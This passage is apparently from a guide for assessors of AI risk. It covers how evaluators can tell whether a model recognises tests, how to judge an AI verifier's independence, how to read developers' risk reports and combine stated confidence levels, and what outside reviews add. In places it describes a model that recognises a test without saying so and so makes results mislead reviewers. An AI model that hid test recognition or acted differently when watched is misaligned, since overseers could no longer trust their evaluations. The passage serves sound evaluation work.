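Dalrymple and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of testing, since any test relies on its inputs being similar enough to those in real use. Their design avoids part of the problem because, if a sound verifier checks every output, it doesn't matter whether the model treats an input as a test. The advantage shrinks if an AI also supplies the world model or acts as the judge. Wang and colleagues note that the value of such a judge depends on whether it is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates.

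How often models mention tests does not give an assessor the probability they need, because a model may recognise a test without saying so, or say so and behave exactly as it otherwise would. The assessor would learn more by running the same task with and without the signs that give a test away, and by comparing the model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. The assessor can also look for evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation. For example, engineers can check that a model has no access to a payment system without asking the model to do anything.

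### Reading a developer's risk report

Developers' risk reports are a good place to look for the assumptions behind a decision to release a model, and outside evaluators such as METR review some of these reports. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines for how developers should assess confidence. They also cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, 13 of whom had a negative view of numerical methods and one a positive view.

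An assessor can still apply the method to a report that states its confidence in words, but has to settle what the words mean. Suppose a report gives five assumptions and calls each "very likely". If that means 95%, the confidence that all five hold is between 75% and 95%. If it means 99%, the range is 95% to 99%. The assessor also has to settle what the report's conclusion means. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can claim with modest confidence that a model poses no cyber risk at all, or make a weaker claim, with more confidence, about the probability of a certain amount of damage. A conclusion such as "the risk is low" could be either, so the assessor should first ask which harm it covers, over what period, and how low the risk is.

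An outside review can find what the developer missed. Barrett and colleagues mention an external review that discovered a risk of inadvertent launch in a missile defence system. A person involved attributed this partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. How much a review adds to the joint confidence depends on what the reviewers could check. If they only reanalyse the developer's test results, they may catch errors in the reasoning, but if the model recognised the tests, the results will mislead them too. Running their own tests reduces that doubt only to the extent that the model can't recognise the new tests. If they find that one of the report's assumptions is false, the assessor should also lower confidence in the others, because the same people probably checked them in the same way.
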